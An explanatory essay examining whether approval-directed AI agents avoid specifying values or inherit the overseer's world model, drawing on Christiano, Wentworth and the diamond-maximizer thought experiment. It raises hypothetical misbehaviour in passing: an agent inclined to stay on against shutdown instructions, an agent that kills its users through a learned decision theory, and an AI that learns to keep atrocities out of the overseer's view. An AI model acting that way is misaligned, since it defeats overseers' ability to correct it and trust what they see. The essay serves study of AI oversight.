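# Does approving an AI's actions import the overseer's picture of the world?

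## Values, world models and the approval of actions

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. In much of this work, somebody states which outcomes are good, in a form that a machine can optimise, and the machine looks for actions that bring them about. Stating the outcomes is called value specification, and it has proved hard even for simple wishes. Other proposals do not require anyone to state the outcomes. A person called the overseer, perhaps with helpers, judges the AI's actions, and developers use those judgements to train or direct the AI to take actions the overseer would endorse. Whether this avoids the difficulty of value specification depends on what judging an action involves.

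### Scoring outcomes and rating actions

Action-level approval is a rating of a single action or step, rather than of the outcome it led to. Suppose an assistant program has drafted an email asking a colleague to move a meeting. Its owner could score the outcome: good if the meeting moves, bad if the colleague takes offence, very bad if the message reaches the whole company. The program then has to predict which outcome each draft would lead to. Alternatively, the owner can read the draft and approve or reject it before the program sends it, without having to list everything that could go wrong.

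Commercial assistants already use a crude version of action approval. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* told users that the program requests permission before "actions of consequence". Safety notes for its earlier agent, Operator, quoted by Futurism, gave sending an email as an example. A permission prompt covers only the action on the screen. Training on approval goes further, because the AI learns from many verdicts to predict the next one and can act on that prediction when the overseer is absent.

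Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score, has exact terms for the concepts in this section. The definitions here follow *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject.

- A reward function is a rule that scores states or the steps between them: $r(s,a)$ is the reward to expect immediately after taking action $a$ in state $s$.
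- A policy is a way of behaving: $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$.
- An action value, or Q-function, is the total future reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on: $q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots \mid S_0 = s, A_0 = a]$.

The discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward matters, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent myopic.

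The email example can be worked through with invented numbers. Suppose a moved meeting is worth 1, an offended colleague is worth −3, and later rewards count in full. A brusque draft is certain to get the meeting moved but has a 40% chance of giving offence, so its action value is 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2. A courteous draft gets the meeting moved 80% of the time and offends 5% of the time, so its action value is 0.8 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.65. The 1 and the −3 come from what the owner cares about, while the percentages come from a view of how colleagues behave. An owner who reads both drafts and picks the courteous one produces the same ranking without writing down any of these numbers. This makes approval attractive, but it is also a reason to suspect that the owner's choice relies on such numbers implicitly.

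Standard practice leans towards rewarding outcomes. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* says that a reward should communicate what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Rating individual moves departs from this advice, and the result can depend on how well the rater understands chess.

### What people value is mostly out of sight

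The percentages in the email example came from a world model, which is the set of things, properties and causal links that a person or an AI uses to predict what will happen. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the reinforcement learning textbook, defines a model as anything that mimics the environment or allows inferences about how it will behave. Given a state and an action, for example, a model might predict the next state and the next reward. A world model's ontology is the kinds of things and properties it contains. The owner's ontology of office life includes colleagues, meetings, moods and grudges, while a mail server's records describe the same email exchange using addresses, timestamps and bytes.

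A latent variable is a quantity in a world model that the model's holder infers and does not observe directly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines observable variables as those to which a decision-maker has immediate access at the point of decision, and all others as latent. The paper gives the planet Neptune as an example. Astronomers inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and it stayed latent in their models until September 1846, when Johann Galle observed it through a telescope, one degree from its calculated position.

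Nobody can observe offence directly. The assistant's owner sees the colleague's short reply agreeing to Thursday, and has to guess whether the colleague is annoyed from the reply's shortness and from what the colleague is usually like. A frown in the corridor the next day would be further evidence, but also indirect.

Most of what people care about is like this, as John Wentworth argued in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People want others to be happy, but someone who smiles may not be. They care about strangers they will never meet or observe in any way. Someone may even care about the happiness of ghosts, which presumably exist only in that person's world model. Wanting something to be true is also different from wanting to believe it. An assistant that hid the colleague's angry reply would make the owner think things were going better, but it would do nothing about the anger.

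A value is defined in terms of latent variables, and a latent variable belongs to a particular model of the world. This is a problem if the AI uses a different model, or starts with a familiar one and later replaces it.

### The diamond maximizer

The standard illustration is a thought experiment about a goal far simpler than human happiness. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, poses the task of specifying a program that would create as much diamond as possible, given practically unlimited computing power. The amount of diamond is precisely defined as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. If the task is still hard, the complexity of human values cannot be the only source of difficulty.

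Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes how a value defined within one world model might fail when the AI changes models. The programmers know about atoms but not nuclei, and they teach the AI atomic physics. The AI's world model then represents each carbon atom as a basic object with the number 6 and a list of its bonds. The programmers write a rule that counts the objects tagged 6 that are bonded to exactly four others tagged 6, and the rule works in that model. Later the AI finds experimental results that atomic physics cannot explain, and it replaces its model with one built from nuclei and quantum fields. The new model predicts better but contains no objects tagged 6. The rule therefore finds nothing to count in any future the AI can foresee, so it cannot favour one action over another.

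Forbidding the replacement limits the AI to considering universes made of classical atoms. It will settle on the simplest such universe that fits the quantum results, which is one where an enormous computer, itself made of atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the output to the AI's camera. The AI will then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation. It isn't obvious what behaviour would follow from that.

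A sensible person would do neither of these things. On learning about nuclei, they would decide that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons and carry on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and offers no formula for it. The step involves deciding what to value. Carbon-14, for example, has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but has two extra neutrons. Somebody has to decide whether a diamond made from it counts, because the old rule doesn't cover a question that nobody could have put in the old model. The entry compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of a person's mental equipment.

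Ontology identification is the general problem of finding what in an AI's world model corresponds to the things its goal is supposed to be about. If the goal is about diamonds, the programmers may not know what diamond is ultimately made of, or they may know exactly and still have no idea how the AI's model represents it. The second problem is likely to cause trouble sooner, since an AI can find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers any new physics.

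*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes a way to repair an agent's goal when its ontology changes. If the goal is a function $U$ on the states of an old ontology $O_0$, the repair is to find a mapping $\phi$ from the new ontology $O_1$ back to $O_0$, so that the agent can score a new state $x$ by $U(\phi(x))$. A good mapping lets each model simulate the other as closely as possible. In the worked example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then discovers that there are five. A computer search for the best mapping matched the ends with the ends and divided the new middle position almost evenly between the two old inner ones. The agent therefore still aims for the right-hand end, as common sense suggests it should.

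The result is encouraging, but the example is very easy because a corridor of five positions has nearly the same structure as a corridor of four. De Blanc also described a harder case, in which an agent has to keep a region at a given temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms, but its new quantum model may not include atoms at all. De Blanc calls the mapping method ad hoc, and the computation becomes intractable for large models.

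One commenter on the Arbital entry thinks the whole difficulty is an artefact of the toy example. The commenter argues that writing a definition of diamond into a fixed model of the world obviously won't work, and that the serious proposals are indirect ones, in which the AI learns from its perceptions what a word refers to and can relearn it under new physics by the same mechanism. This seems right as an objection to hand-written definitions like the count of 6-objects, and it matters here because approval is also an indirect proposal. But a word whose meaning is learned still has to refer to something in the AI's model, and the commenter grants that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

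The severity of the problem depends on how much the AI's model of the world differs from a human's. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) give an easy case, in which a human thinks of a diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while an AI keeps a separate variable for what is at each point in space. A short program can translate between the two. They think a deep mismatch over physics is a useful illustration but not very likely to occur. They worry more about a messy mismatch, in which the AI's concepts are neither finer nor coarser versions of human ones, and may not be recognisable to a human as concepts.

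### Wrong forecasts and missing concepts

An overseer can misjudge an action in two different ways, and the email example shows both. The first is a prediction error. The owner approved the courteous draft, believing it had a 5% chance of giving offence. Suppose this colleague reads elaborate courtesy as sarcasm, and the true chance is 50%. The action value drops to 0.8 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.7, which is worse than the brusque draft, so the owner has approved the wrong one. The owner and the assistant both have the concept of offence, but the owner misjudged how likely it was. Someone who knows the colleague could correct that estimate.

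Suppose instead that the assistant predicts this colleague better than anyone, down to the timing and wording of replies, using thousands of internal quantities, and that no clear function of those quantities amounts to offence. The penalty of 3 for offence then applies to something with no clear counterpart in the assistant's model, which is an ontology mismatch. More observations of the colleague would improve everyone's forecasts but might never supply that counterpart.

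The mismatch can persist even when the forecasts agree perfectly. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents that assign the same probability to every observation they share but explain those observations with different latent variables, so no test of their predictions would reveal the difference. The paper notes that concepts seem to converge a good deal in practice. For example, babies learn words from a handful of examples, and neural networks contain much structure that people can interpret. But suppose each agent's latent variable fully explains why separate parts of the observations are correlated. One agent can then be sure that its variable is a function of the other's, whatever the other's may be, only if each part of the observations is enough to determine the value of its own variable. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets this condition, because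 any sizeable portion of the gas reveals it. Offence seems less likely to meet it, because a single email rarely settles whether someone is offended.

A formal model can easily leave this case out. Friedl and colleagues, for instance, assume that every variable has a unique name by which a questioner can ask about it, so only its value is in doubt. Real overseers may be unsure of the facts and also lack the concepts to ask about them. When *The Pointers Problem* considers asking people to rank an AI's actions, it lists inaccurate world models as one obstacle and, as another, actions that do not fit into those models at all, as genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's.

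Under approval, nobody writes the rule that counts 6-objects or defines offence. The question is whether this avoids the problem of specifying values, or each approval already contains the overseer's forecasts and concepts and so fails when the AI models the world differently. Paul Christiano holds that approval avoids the problem, because his approval-directed agent, described in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, only has to take the action it expects the overseer would rate highest after long consideration. Wentworth holds that approval inherits the problem, because overseers can rank actions only by expectations formed in their own world model. This leaves open the pointers problem of what, if anything, the latent variables in that model correspond to elsewhere. Abram Demski, who proposed policy alignment in *Policy Alignment* (2018), considers it desirable to inherit the overseer's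 beliefs, because a helpful AI should do what is best by the human's own beliefs and values taken together.

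## The case that approving actions avoids specifying values

Christiano set out his proposal in 2014, when most work on AI safety assumed that powerful machines would pursue goals and asked how to make those goals agreeable. In the essay, which is on Arbital, he described another way for a machine to choose. An agent, Arthur, works for a human overseer, Hugh. For every action it could take, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered the action at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If $R(a)$ is Hugh's considered rating of action $a$, on a scale from 0 to 1, Arthur chooses

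$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[R(a)]$$

where the expectation covers Arthur's uncertainty about what Hugh would say.

The formula doesn't include outcomes or the ratings of later actions. Arthur acts on predicted ratings, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs and relax while they work. Christiano thinks this is often the whole point of automation.

If Arthur always takes the action Hugh would rate highest, no other rule would earn it higher ratings, but the actions it takes can still be poor. In chess, Arthur would make the moves Hugh thinks are good, and a stronger player would often make different ones.

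### What a rating should express

Christiano advises Hugh, the overseer, to rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences, so Hugh still has to think about outcomes. The simplest scheme gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else. If Arthur, the AI, could predict Hugh perfectly, that scheme would be good enough, and Arthur would do exactly what Hugh would have told it to. But Arthur is usually uncertain, and then the scheme can encourage recklessness.

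Suppose Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge. It puts the chance of a collapse at 1%, and it believes Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. Under the simple scheme, there is a 99% chance that Hugh's rating for crossing is 1, so the expected rating is 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying put. Arthur therefore drives across, and it would do the same if it put the chance of a collapse at 49%.

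Christiano suggests two remedies and thinks Hugh should probably use both. Hugh can judge the action by the information Arthur had, giving crossing a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. He can also make the ratings reflect the stakes, giving a very bad rating to crossing a bridge that collapses and only a small penalty to needless caution. That penalty has to be very small. Suppose a safe crossing gets 1, a disastrous one gets 0, and waiting gets $w$ whatever happens to the bridge. Arthur waits only if $w$ is above 0.99, so if Hugh gives waiting 0.95, Arthur still drives across.

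Choosing $w$ means deciding how bad a collapse is compared with a delay, which is the same sort of judgement that value specification requires. But Hugh has less work to do, because he makes this judgement for one bridge when it comes up, instead of for every possible outcome in advance.

Christiano adds that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him before acting, even if Arthur has correctly predicted what Hugh wants. Arthur will then also ask when its prediction is wrong.

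### The ceiling on performance

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the less capable of the two limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. An agent that could take only actions Hugh understands would be of limited use, and Christiano proposes several ways to improve Hugh's ability to judge actions.

Since the rating is hypothetical, we can suppose that Hugh thinks about each decision for longer than would be practical, with powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. He can also rate smaller steps, such as a chess program's choices about which branch of its search tree to explore next, instead of its final move. If the program makes billions of these choices a second, and each is one that Hugh would endorse after careful thought, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh.

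The overseer can also improve over time. Arthur might advise Hugh while he rates actions, help him define a better overseer, or oversee a more powerful successor. Christiano expects a simple agent and a simple overseer to reach the desired result if people scale them up together, provided that the early overseers approve of handing over to stronger ones and can recognise which changes are improvements.

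Very long reflection risks changing the person who does it. After long enough, someone might care less about the real world or become convinced that they live in a simulation. Christiano therefore prefers something like a few hours at a desk under normal conditions, which is easier to predict but gives Hugh less time to understand what he is evaluating.

In a later essay, also on Arbital, Christiano grouped approval-directed agents with two similar designs under the name of act-based agents. An imitation learner takes the action its user would tell it to take, and a narrow value learner takes the action its user would prefer it to take. He accepted that such agents have only as much foresight as their users, who therefore need to be roughly their intellectual peers. He thought it was enough if a person could understand within a few days a decision the AI made in a few seconds. The person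 can use other AI systems to do this or delegate the job to people they trust. He thought the arrangement should last, at most, until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable.

The idea has long gone by other names. According to *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Holden Karnofsky got the idea of process-based supervision mainly from Christiano, and since 2025 it has also been called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

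Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, argues that the ceiling is a more serious problem than Christiano's remedies allow. IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is Christiano's scheme for building strong overseers out of weaker ones. Byrnes doubts that it would work very well, but thinks approval-direction itself may have some merit. A person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, so no human could inspect an AI's plans one at a time. A learned imitation of the overseer has to do it, and the imitation is limited by what the overseer knows. Byrnes imagines an AI working on nanotechnology that considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The overseer doesn't know what the phrase means, so the imitation can't evaluate the plan either.

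This difficulty differs from the one in chess. A weak player has the same concepts as a grandmaster and mostly lacks calculation, which more time and computers can supply. Hugh has to learn a new concept before he can rate a plan about plasma flux resonances, and it's less clear that more time and assistants will give him one. Even when the overseer knows the concepts, being smarter than the agent may not be enough to oversee it. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes the difficulty of overseeing even a weaker agent as a serious obstacle to approval-direction.

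### Commitments that can wait

About a year after the first essay, Christiano restated the proposal more abstractly in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*. The agent picks the action $a$ that maximises $V(a)$, which is how good its human operator would consider that action upon reflection. Christiano compared this agent with one that maximises a utility function $U$, which scores each outcome by how good it is.

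Many researchers believed that building a utility maximiser safely required first answering some hard philosophical questions. It needs a decision theory, a rule for getting from beliefs and goals to a choice, and theorists disagree about which is right. It needs a prior, the set of probabilities it starts from before seeing any evidence. Its values need a definite form, such as one real number per outcome, that can handle infinite quantities and tiny chances of enormous payoffs. Its designers also need to account for the agent being part of the world it acts on, which means it could damage itself. If they get any of these wrong, the agent may never correct the mistake, because it judges any proposed correction by the standard it already has.

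Christiano claims that an approval-directed agent can start with provisional answers to all of these questions, because a bad answer does harm only by recommending a bad action, and Hugh can disapprove of the action. Suppose a stranger asks an AI for its owner's savings and promises an astronomically large reward in return. A utility maximiser that multiplies the payoff by its tiny probability might hand over the money. An approval-directed agent predicts that Hugh would find this absurd and keeps the money, even if nobody has worked out what is wrong with the multiplication. It also doesn't try to make future AI systems share its prior, because it leaves that choice to Hugh's judgement too.

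The same reasoning applies to an agent that has instructions to switch itself off but calculates that it would serve its users better by staying on. The agent shuts down if Hugh would rate that action more highly. Christiano concedes that this does little to explain how a reasoner should recognise and allow for its own possible errors, because it leaves that problem to the overseer.

In a comment on Arbital, Christiano reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, that the agent's model of the overseer could reintroduce the commitments. An agent that learns to predict Hugh might generalise that Hugh approves of whatever maximises expected utility, using a learned notion of utility and a learned decision theory that don't quite match Hugh's. It might then kill its users because the learned theory favours doing so. Christiano replies that a human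 would find this a comically bad prediction about what Hugh approves of, and he thinks it is pretty easy to predict that people won't generally endorse actions that leave them dead.

Killing the user is an extreme case, which supports his reply, because only a very poor predictor would get it wrong. But for the same reason, the reply shows less about subtler cases. If the learned theory of Hugh were wrong about how much risk he would accept on a bridge, the prediction wouldn't look comical, and people might not notice the mistake.

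Christiano's argument is about what designers have to write down. The ratings given by Hugh, the overseer, still depend on his own prior and his attitude to small probabilities, so approval replaces an explicit and possibly permanent set of assumptions with his unstated ones. The advantage is that Hugh can change his mind, and the agent's behaviour will change with it.

### Two boxes and a diamond

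The most important claim in the abstract version is that an overseer needs to know less to judge an AI's action than to judge a whole possible future. Judging a future might require thinking about billions of years and worlds as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. A person would probably have to learn more than humanity yet knows, and become much wiser, before their judgement was worth much. To judge an AI's action well enough to guide it, Christiano says, a person needs to know everything the AI knows "and nothing more".

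He illustrates this with an AI that has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. With enough reflection, people could find out which one. But to reward the right choice, they only need to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given the AI's evidence and thinking time. If they use at least that much evidence and think for at least that long, an AI that predicts their opinion will do as well as one that predicts where the diamond is.

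A standard result in probability explains why. Let $D$ be the event that the diamond is in box A, $e$ the AI's evidence and $h$ the overseer's. If $h$ includes everything in $e$, and the two start from the same prior, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(D \mid h) \,\big|\, e\big] = P(D \mid e).$$

The AI's best guess at the overseer's opinion is the same as its own opinion. Suppose the AI's evidence makes it 70% likely that the diamond is in box A. An overseer with the same evidence also says 70%. An overseer who later learns the truth will be certain, but the AI sees a 70% chance that the overseer will be certain of A. The expected rating of A is therefore 0.7 in both cases, and the AI picks A, as it would if it wanted the diamond.

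The equality can fail if the AI has evidence the overseer lacks. Suppose the AI has seen an X-ray and is 90% sure the diamond is in box A, while the overseer has seen only an unreliable label and thinks there is a 60% chance it is in B. The AI expects ratings of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so it takes B, even though it estimates only a 10% chance that the diamond is there. The error is in the overseer's prediction, and showing the overseer the X-ray would correct it.

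If the claim is right, people can actually do the necessary reflection. They can spend a week, for example, examining a decision with the help of AI assistants. Their verdicts can then be used for supervised learning, the ordinary method of training a system on cases with known answers. Christiano thought this moved such schemes from "very speculative" to something people could build straight away. It also replaced the very long reflection in the abstract proposal with a short one, and he called it a big open question whether the short one could leave people well enough informed.

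Both parties in the example have the concept of a diamond and agree on what the boxes are, so the example tests whether the overseer has enough facts. An AI whose physics had no clear counterpart for diamonds, like the one that replaced its model of atoms tagged 6, would know things that the overseer couldn't understand just by looking at an X-ray. To know everything the AI knows, the overseer would then also have to understand how the AI represents the world, which is a much stronger requirement than having the same evidence.

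### How many concepts have to be shared

Christiano saw this problem from the start. One of the three big concerns he listed in the 2014 essay on Arbital was whether people could define approval-directed agents by examples or whether the agents "already need a shared vocabulary with their programmers". He was cautiously optimistic that examples would be enough.

The difficulty of defining approval depends on what the AI already understands. In the easy case, the AI shares all of people's concepts and can assign a probability to any sentence in natural language. The designers then ask it how Hugh, the overseer, would rate an action on a scale from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. The program repeats this question for each action. Replacing Hugh with a better overseer only requires rewording the question.

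At the other extreme, the AI can assess only perfectly precise statements, such as "this algorithm returns this output." It then shares only the most primitive concepts with people, so somebody has to define Hugh's considered approval mathematically. Christiano had tried to write such definitions and was hesitant about them. He expected real systems to fall between these extremes, sharing some concepts with people more reliably than others.

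Christiano was less comfortable with systems that learn what approval is only from labelled examples. The method is easy to use on a small scale. He had recently written a program that chose between two ways of taking the next step in a calculation, and he could have labelled some situations "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his choice. But he would not have wanted to rely on this method when the stakes were high. He later thought that approval-direction could work for systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, the method used to train modern neural networks, and that learning from examples was the closest of his cases to this.

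Modern language models have features of both the easy case and the harder one, because they learned from examples and can answer questions in ordinary English. We can't tell from their fluency whether they share our concepts. Christiano and colleagues worried that as such models improve, it will become less clear whether they are explaining their own beliefs or only predicting what a human would say.

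The AI also has to find Hugh in its world model. Arbital's definition of $V$ refers to "the operator", and an AI that represents the world in an unfamiliar way needs a way to identify which part of its model represents the operator. Christiano wrote that this problem is closely related to ontology identification, which the diamond maximizer illustrates. He saw it as separate from the questions about rational agency that approval lets designers postpone, and said that it "will need to be resolved on either approach".

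That seems fair as a comparison between the two designs, because a utility function that mentions people also has to identify them. Approval may even make the task smaller, since designers have to identify only one person's considered judgement, not everything that person cares about, and can sample it by asking. But the samples are only what Hugh said after a limited time, and the AI still has to learn that they stand for what he would say after thinking properly.

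It is also hard to say where judging an action stops and judging an outcome begins. In his Arbital essay on act-based agents, Christiano considered a single chess move. A person may want to castle, to avoid losing a bishop, to win the game, to earn their research team respect by winning, and to live a fulfilling life. He admitted that he didn't know which differences along this scale mattered, or exactly what made a preference "narrow". Even the narrowest of these preferences, to castle, has meaning only for someone who understands chess.

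Christiano claims that designers can avoid writing down which outcomes are good, and can avoid some questions about rational choice that they might have to settle to build a utility maximiser. His proposal still relies on the overseer's forecasts, since he tells Hugh to base his ratings on them, and he accepts that this limits performance. On concepts, he claims only that approval is no worse off than the alternative, with some hope that examples and a partly shared language will be enough.

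By 2021 the problem of concepts had become central to Christiano's work. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of a report he wrote there with Cotra and Xu, identifies the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. According to the report itself, he had been considering ways for people to learn what an AI knows, and ontology identification emerged as the most obvious obstacle. If an AI cares about something that is simple in its own model, people who have that model may still be unable to tell whether its proposed actions are dangerous. This position is less optimistic than the one he took in 2014, although he and his colleagues thought the problem might be soluble.

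One proposal keeps the idea that an overseer should judge only what is close at hand. A person would use the AI's answers to compare possible versions of themselves a day from now, preferring, for instance, one who had eaten to one who had missed a meal. The preferred version would choose a successor in the same way, and so on through a long series of people who might grow wiser over time. The AI would then choose its present action by predicting how much the last of them would like it. Nobody today would have to evaluate the far future or understand concepts that only later people will have.

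For this purpose, the AI only has to correctly answer questions that already make sense to the person asking and have an unambiguous answer. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" accepts that important things may happen which people have no way to ask about. It gives the example of Bob, who has tiny machines in his brain. If Bob picks the number 7 at random and the machines influenced his choice, the paper accepts "randomness" as an explanation, because people have no more detailed account of such choices that could be wrong. But if a machine has replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts, and makes him say that Paris is the capital of France, it would be plainly false to say that he answered because he learned it in school.

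## The case that approval depends on the overseer's hidden variables

Christiano has his overseer, Hugh, rate actions by the consequences Hugh expects. Hugh needs a model of the world to form these expectations, and most of what he cares about consists of latent variables in that model, which he infers but never observes. John Wentworth's argument implies that Hugh's ratings depend on the model both for the forecast and for the meaning of what he is forecasting.

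### A person as a Bayesian agent

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth models a person as an agent that holds probabilities, updates them correctly on evidence and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Real people are much less orderly, but the simplification favours the overseer, because any problem that remains can't come from human irrationality. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, a 2026 introduction to Wentworth's later work, adds that he claims only that a probabilistic model often approximates the behaviour of a capable mind well, not that brains literally contain tables of probabilities.

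The agent's world model is a causal graph, which is a set of variables $X$ joined by arrows that run from causes to effects and never form a loop. In the email example, the tone of the draft affects whether the colleague takes offence, and both offence and a busy morning make a short reply more likely. The agent sees the short reply and infers the rest. A utility function $u(X)$ scores the variables, and the agent chooses

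$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_H[u(X) \mid o, \mathrm{do}(a)]$$

Here $o$ is what the agent has observed, and the $H$ means that the probabilities come from the human's model. The term $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the agent works out what would happen if it chose action $a$, which can differ from what it would conclude on hearing that $a$ had happened.

Nearly all the inputs to $u$ are latent, including ordinary objects. A toddler infers a ball from the light that reaches their eyes. Atoms are latent too, since even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. The agent still wants the variables themselves to have good values, whether or not it ever learns them. In a later review of his post, Wentworth imagines paying someone to etch his name on a plaque and send it out of the solar system on a spacecraft. If someone removed the plaque just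 before launch, he would have lost what he paid for and might never know.

A person's model also has to represent a world much bigger than their head. Wentworth's solution is lazy evaluation, a programming technique. A computer can store an endless list of whole numbers as a rule ("start at 1 and keep adding 1") and work out the thousandth entry only when a program needs it. Similarly, a person's model could be a compact set of rules that produces variables on demand.

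An agent can also evaluate utility lazily. If $u(X) = f_1(X_1) + f_2(X_2) + \dots$ and a decision affects only $X_3$, the agent can compare $f_3(X_3)$ across its options and ignore the other terms. Wentworth values the happiness of a random person in Mumbai but never has to estimate it, because nothing he does affects that person in a way he can predict.

The shortcut is safe only if the agent knows which variables its decision affects, and an overseer judging someone else's action may not know this. If the overseer doesn't foresee that an AI's action also changes $X_7$, the rating leaves out $f_7$, however much the overseer cares about $X_7$.

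The latent variables in a person's world model feel to that person like real things they can learn about. Wentworth therefore calls these variables pointers. His pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another world model, correspond to them, and to define "correspond" precisely enough to give an AI an objective. Some pointers have no target. For example, people have the concept of a perpetual motion machine, but probably nothing in the world corresponds to it.

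A utility function needs inputs, so it isn't clear what it would mean for an AI to learn someone's values without a way to identify those inputs in the AI's world model. Wentworth compares the AI to a system that is supposed to imitate a text-search program but has no access to text. The AI could adopt the person's world model, but then its predictions may be wrong. If it uses a better model, the inputs to the person's utility function may not exist in it. Designers can't choose the person's model, although they can improve the AI's.

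One reviewer of the post thinks the dilemma depends partly on treating the person as having a fixed model. People learn, so the reviewer proposes starting with a loose basic ontology whose states $s_0$ have rewards $r(s_0)$. Each detailed hypothesis about the world then comes with a map $\iota$ from its states to the basic ones, so a detailed state $s$ gets the reward $r(\iota(s))$. The agent can change its mind about which hypothesis is true without losing track of what it wants. This explains how an agent can value latent variables while being wrong about the world. But the basic ontology never changes, and every hypothesis needs a map to it, so somebody or something still has to supply the correspondence Wentworth asks about.

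### Ranking actions instead of pictures

Before discussing approval, Wentworth considers a scheme with a more obvious flaw. An AI shows a person pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. If the pictures don't show it, the person ranks that world about as high as a similar one without the genocide. If they include a news photograph of mass graves, the person ranks that world low, but the AI may learn only that people prefer mass killings to stay out of the news. The person ranks worlds by estimating their utility from the pictures, so the AI learns to raise that estimate.

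The natural repair is to drop the pictures. The AI tells the person what actions it could take, and the person ranks the actions directly. Wentworth grants that this might work if people were ideal reasoners with accurate models and unlimited computing power, and if they knew exactly where each of the AI's actions fitted into those models. He gives three ways in which they fall short:

- People don't have the processing power to predict all the effects of an AI's action.
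- Even with enough processing power, their models may be too inaccurate to predict those effects correctly.
- The action may not fit into their models at all, as with genetic engineering and premodern thinkers.

The human ranks the AI's possible actions by $\mathbb{E}_H[u(X) \mid o, \mathrm{do}(a)]$, the same quantity that guides their own choices, except that $a$ is now the AI's action. The expectation has to be under the human's model, because $u$ is defined only on that model's variables. We can't simply replace the human's probabilities with the AI's better ones, because the AI's model may not contain those variables. The ranking is therefore reliable only if the human's model can represent $\mathrm{do}(a)$, the human can compute the expectation, and the result is accurate.

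The extra time, computers and assistants that Christiano gives Hugh partly meet the first condition. More evidence helps with the second, but Wentworth points out that the model has to be right about latent variables, such as whether the colleague was offended, while people usually measure a model's accuracy by how well it predicts what they will observe. If offence has no counterpart outside the models, it is hard to say what would make a model right about it.

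Hugh's computers and assistants help least with the third condition. Suppose an AI asked a medieval farmer to approve a change to the material in wheat seed that carries traits from parent to offspring. The farmer's model of the world doesn't include this material, so the farmer has to treat the proposal as something more familiar. A farmer who took it for a kind of breeding might approve, and one who took it for sorcery probably wouldn't. If the AI promised only that the wheat would resist disease, the farmer could easily rate that outcome, but would have to take the AI's word that the change would produce it.

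Approval does avoid part of the pointers problem. Wentworth makes an exception for AI that purely mimics humans, because he thinks its difficulties come mostly from the humans' own shortcomings. An approval-directed agent is similar because it aims at a rating, which is something Hugh would say or write down. It has to find Hugh in its world model, but not happiness or offence. It can therefore work exactly as Christiano designed it even if nobody has solved the pointers problem. But the problem still arises when Hugh asks whether the actions he rates highly are actually good.

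The ratings can't answer that question, because they contain only his estimates. Averaging over the latent variables gives a new utility function that depends only on observations and actions:

$$u'(o,a) = \mathbb{E}_H[u(X) \mid o, \mathrm{do}(a)]$$

Someone who cared directly about $u'$ would give every action the same rating as someone who cared about $u$. For example, one overseer might want a diamond and trust the label on a box, while another wants the box with that label, whatever it contains. If both can judge only by the label, an AI that learns from their ratings can't tell them apart. The difference would matter as soon as the AI knew the label was wrong.

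### Two boxes, two kinds of error

Christiano's choice between two boxes can be extended to separate a wrong forecast from a missing concept. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

The first version repeats the case of the X-ray and the unreliable label, with the boxes swapped. The overseer goes by the label and gives box A a 0.6 chance of holding the diamond, while the AI gives box B a 0.9 chance. An agent that follows the overseer's ratings takes box A.

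More information can correct the overseer's choice. The overseer starts with odds of 0.4 to 0.6, or 2 to 3, that the diamond is in box B. Then a scanner that picks the right box 70% of the time points to B. That reading is 7/3 times as likely if the diamond is in B as if it is in A, so the odds become 2/3 × 7/3 = 14/9, a probability of about 0.61. One mediocre scan is therefore enough to change the choice. Evidence 13.5 times as likely if the diamond is in B would raise the overseer's probability from 0.4 to the AI's figure of 0.9.

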